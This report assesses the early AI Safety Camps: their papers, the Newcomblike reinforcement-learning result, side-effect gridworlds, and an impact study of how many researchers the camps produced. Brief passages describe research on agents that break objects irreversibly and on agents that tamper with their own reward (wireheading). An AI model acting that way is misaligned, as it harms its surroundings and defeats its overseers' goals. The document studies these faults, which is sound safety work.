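Within weeks of the Gran Canaria camp, its organisers reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop ways to train AI systems from human feedback, had given the bounded rationality team money to continue its work. The gridworld team had written a blog post and was submitting its code to a public collection, and the Safe AF team was writing a paper. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and another eight felt more motivated to do research or more confident about it. Ellen and Linsefors added that many participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

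The organisers compared these results with two of the targets from the February proposal. They thought the camp might still produce three promising draft papers, and they wrote that it had taken less than a month to reach the target of three participants with funding or a research role. They did not name the three. Christiano's grant alone could have been enough to reach that target, since the teams had about four members each. The claim is therefore believable, but it may rest mostly on one donor's decision. The organisers didn't return to another target, that three of the five teams would go home with a first draft.

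The organisers' list of team outputs is incomplete, and anyone can add to it. For Gran Canaria it has one paper, one piece of software and one blog post, and nothing from the team that Christiano funded. It dates the paper to December 2020, more than two years after the proposal's six-month deadline. Drafts can circulate privately, so the list doesn't establish whether the camp met its target of three.

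### Learning when others can predict the agent

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) came from Safe AF. It is about what happens when a learning agent's surroundings react to its habits. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose it for a spotlight presentation.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The usual theory assumes that the result of an action depends only on the situation and the action. In a Newcomblike environment, the result also depends on the agent's policy, which is the probability of it choosing each action. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that, in a trial, drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they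 treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving earns more. Once many such cars are on the road and everybody knows they are careful, people start cutting them off, so careful driving earns less than it did in the trial.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But if the predictor is good, people who take only the opaque box usually end up with much more money. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between the principle of dominance (choose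 what is better whatever the boxes hold) and the principle of maximising expected utility.

Bell and colleagues use smaller sums, and their predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and otherwise takes both. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, while the transparent box always contains 5. Taking only the opaque box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Weighted by how often the agent makes each choice, the overall average is 5 + 5p.

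| Probability of taking only the opaque box | Average from the opaque box | Average from both boxes | Average the agent actually earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A value-based learner estimates what each action earns and increasingly picks the one with the higher estimate. If it starts by taking one box with probability 0.8, it finds that taking both boxes earns 13 and taking one earns 8, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Both estimates fall, but the gap stays at 5, so the agent continues to shift until it always takes both boxes and earns 5, rather than the 10 it would earn by always taking one.

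The main theorem generalises this. If the agent's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate, it can only settle on a ratifiable policy, which is one where every action taken is the best available to an agent following that policy. If some other action were better, the estimates would eventually reflect that and the agent would switch. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, so the agent cannot settle on the policy that earns most. The result depends on the agent continuing to try every action. An agent that stopped experimenting early could keep taking only the opaque box, because it would never find out that taking both earns more.

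A learner may also fail to settle. In a second puzzle, Death in Damascus, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts you will be. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a common type of learner nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best, so it never mixes evenly. If it favours Damascus, Death goes there and Aleppo starts to look better. A learner whose action probabilities change gradually with its estimates reliably found the right mixture in simulations of a similar problem, provided its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem and proved that even this learner never settles in it.

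They think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, and they do not argue that reinforcement learning generally fails around other people. Some value-based learners find the best policy in some cases, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy. The paper is mainly useful for predicting where the standard methods will go wrong.

The paper acknowledges support from the camp's organisers and funders, and from the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. One of its four authors, Caspar Oesterheld, was already writing about learning in Newcomb-like problems in 2018, so he might have pursued the subject without the camp, but it is less clear that the four would have worked on it together.

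### Test environments for side effects

Jessica Cooper, Karol Kubicki, Gavin Leech and Tom McGrath worked on the more practical problem of discouraging robots from making unnecessary changes to their surroundings. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalise it for breaking a vase in its path. The designer could add that penalty, but could never list everything else the robot should leave alone. Researchers therefore look for a general solution, and they need simple environments in which to compare their ideas.

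Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had published a set of such environments a few months before the camp. In the one for side effects, a box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can recover it. When DeepMind (2017) tried two leading learning agents, both took irreversible actions there. The camp team wanted its own environments added to this set. It published them in 2018 as *Preventing Side-effects in Gridworlds*, and other researchers have since used at least three:

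- a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent should go around it;
- a person paces back and forth, and the agent should reach the goal without bumping into them;
- a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not get in its way.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used the vase environment to test giving an agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other things later, such as putting flowers in the vase. An ordinary agent broke the vase in every episode. Agents with the exact version of the new reward never did, and agents with an approximation that needs less computation broke it in about one episode in eight. An older method, which rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting point, also scored perfectly, but it failed in the box environment, where the agent has to do something irreversible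 to reach the goal. The vase environment is therefore a useful first check, but too easy to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

The pallet tests for the opposite fault, since an agent that loses reward whenever anything changes may start preventing changes that have nothing to do with it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used the pallet and the pacing person to test a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. They gave an agent 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 2 points, a penalty the agent did not observe, if it caused the side effect. An agent that reaches the goal but knocks the person over therefore scores lower than one that stands still.

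This reuse is better evidence of value than a publication count, because other researchers chose these environments over alternatives. Krakovna was one of the camp's advisers, so her interest is not entirely independent, but Turner and his two co-authors are not among the advisers whom Ellen and Linsefors named. The organisers' targets also had a weakness, because this project was much like that of the imaginary team in their proposal, yet it did not count towards the first target without a draft paper.

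### Papers, code and posts from all four camps

The organisers' list has 21 entries for the first four camps.

| Camp | Teams | Teams with an entry | Papers | Software | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Canaria | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prague | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Madrid | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Toronto (online) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The Gran Canaria post is personal, not a team's work. Four papers from 30 teams is not many for a programme whose original goal was to produce papers. If posts and code count too, as they did from Prague onwards, at least 18 teams produced something they were willing to share.

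One of the Prague papers, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, is about recognising when an agent receives a false reward signal. Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh presented it at a 2019 AI safety workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk wrote the other Prague paper, a journal article on how governments make policy decisions and what that means for reducing risks from AI.

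A Madrid team presented a poster at the same IJCAI workshop. Its paper, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classifies the ways an agent that is partly embedded in the world it acts on might tamper with its own reward instead of doing its task. The team posted it online in June 2019, within two months of the camp. These workshop papers are close to the modest, quickly finished work the original organisers had in mind.

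Three members of a four-person team from the Toronto camp kept working together afterwards and published a series of posts on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They shared their full results privately with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, but decided against publishing them widely because they worried about the publicity. Any public count of the camps' output may therefore miss some useful work.

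The organisers' list also includes doubts about how much the camps contributed. Justin Shovelain estimated that only about a quarter of the work on the Gran Canaria blog post took place as part of the camp. According to a note in the list, the Prague camp probably contributed little directly to Jan Kulveit's post about human values, since he was busy with other things during the retreat. Ellen thought that Adam Shimi, of the goal-directedness team, would probably have written about as many posts without the camp. Nobody has published similar estimates for most of the other entries.

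### Counting new researchers

The camp aimed to produce researchers as well as publications. In January 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to count the researchers it had produced, in Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The camp's organisers commissioned the study and paid Arb, a research firm, $10,000 for it. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both camp alumni, Yagudin from a Prague team and Leech from the gridworld team. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but both directors and the current organisers could comment before publication.

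One of the study's two parts was a survey of participants from all editions, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (elsewhere the study's report gives five). Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey like this, so Holton and Yagudin didn't rely on it for their main estimate. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for only 4 of 249 participants, or 1.6%.

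Holton and Yagudin also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since their camp but not before it, excluding the camp project and any follow-up. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

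Eight is a small number, so chance alone means the true rate could be between about 4% and 15%. The method could also overcount, because someone who first published after a camp might have done so anyway. It could undercount too, because the second filter removes experienced AI researchers whom the camp persuaded to work on safety, and these may be some of the most valuable converts.

The cost estimate is rougher. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. They summarised the result as $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, pairing the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high rate. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000, so the full range is tenfold. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people to build up their skills cost about $53,000 per person per year, so the camp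 looks cheaper on all but the most pessimistic of these assumptions.

None of this measures how good the new researchers are. Holton and Yagudin named some of them, including Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, and Lucius Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research. They chose Leech from the survey respondents as their example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. He may well be typical, but he was the director of the firm doing the assessment, and the camp was its client, so someone else would have been a better choice.

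### What the estimate leaves out

Holton tracked only people from online editions, so Toronto is the only one of the first four camps in the sample, and it has no separate figure. Holton and Yagudin said they chose these editions because enough time had passed to see what participants did next, and because a shared online format should remove differences due to location and organisation. In a later comment, Holton said that the early camps probably drew more people who were already committed, because AI safety was a more obscure interest then, and that people's choices would also have depended on where they lived.

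Jan Kulveit still thought the basic problem with the analysis was that it treated the camps as one thing, when their format, structure, leadership and participants had differed so much. Holton's choice to keep the in-person camps out of the main estimate only partly addresses this, because the survey combines all editions and the cost calculation applies a rate from three past editions to larger future ones. Someone could do the same tracking for the camps in Gran Canaria, Prague and Madrid, which had 75 places in total and whose participants have had longer to publish.

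Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to the focus on conversion. He wrote that MATS mostly helps people who might have entered the field anyway become competent sooner, and that the assessment didn't count this benefit. He also thought the assessment should have included the experience people gain by leading projects. He questioned a comparison between the cost of producing a new researcher and the cost of funding an existing one for a year, because someone has to pay to produce a researcher before a funder can support one. Linsefors agreed that training research leads is valuable, but replied that AI Safety Camp and MATS help different people and shouldn't be treated as two versions of the same thing.

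A commenter who signed as Gavin, apparently Gavin Leech, argued that the online figures probably don't apply to the early camps. For him in 2018, the most important benefits were encouragement and less uncertainty about whether he belonged in the field, which he called a "hero licence". He imagined that this works twenty times better in person. He guessed that perhaps a quarter of his fellow participants needed it, and suggested counting such people for somewhat less, because independence and conviction are so valuable in research. The factor of twenty is a figure of speech, and he was judging a camp he had liked. If he is right about himself, though, the camp had a benefit that a list of papers would not show.

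He also contrasted the first camp's high acceptance rate with that of MATS, which he recalled as around 3% in 2023 (Kidd put it at about 15%). Rejection does the most harm to people who are already unsure of themselves, and he thought some programme should be open to the large majority of seriously interested applicants.
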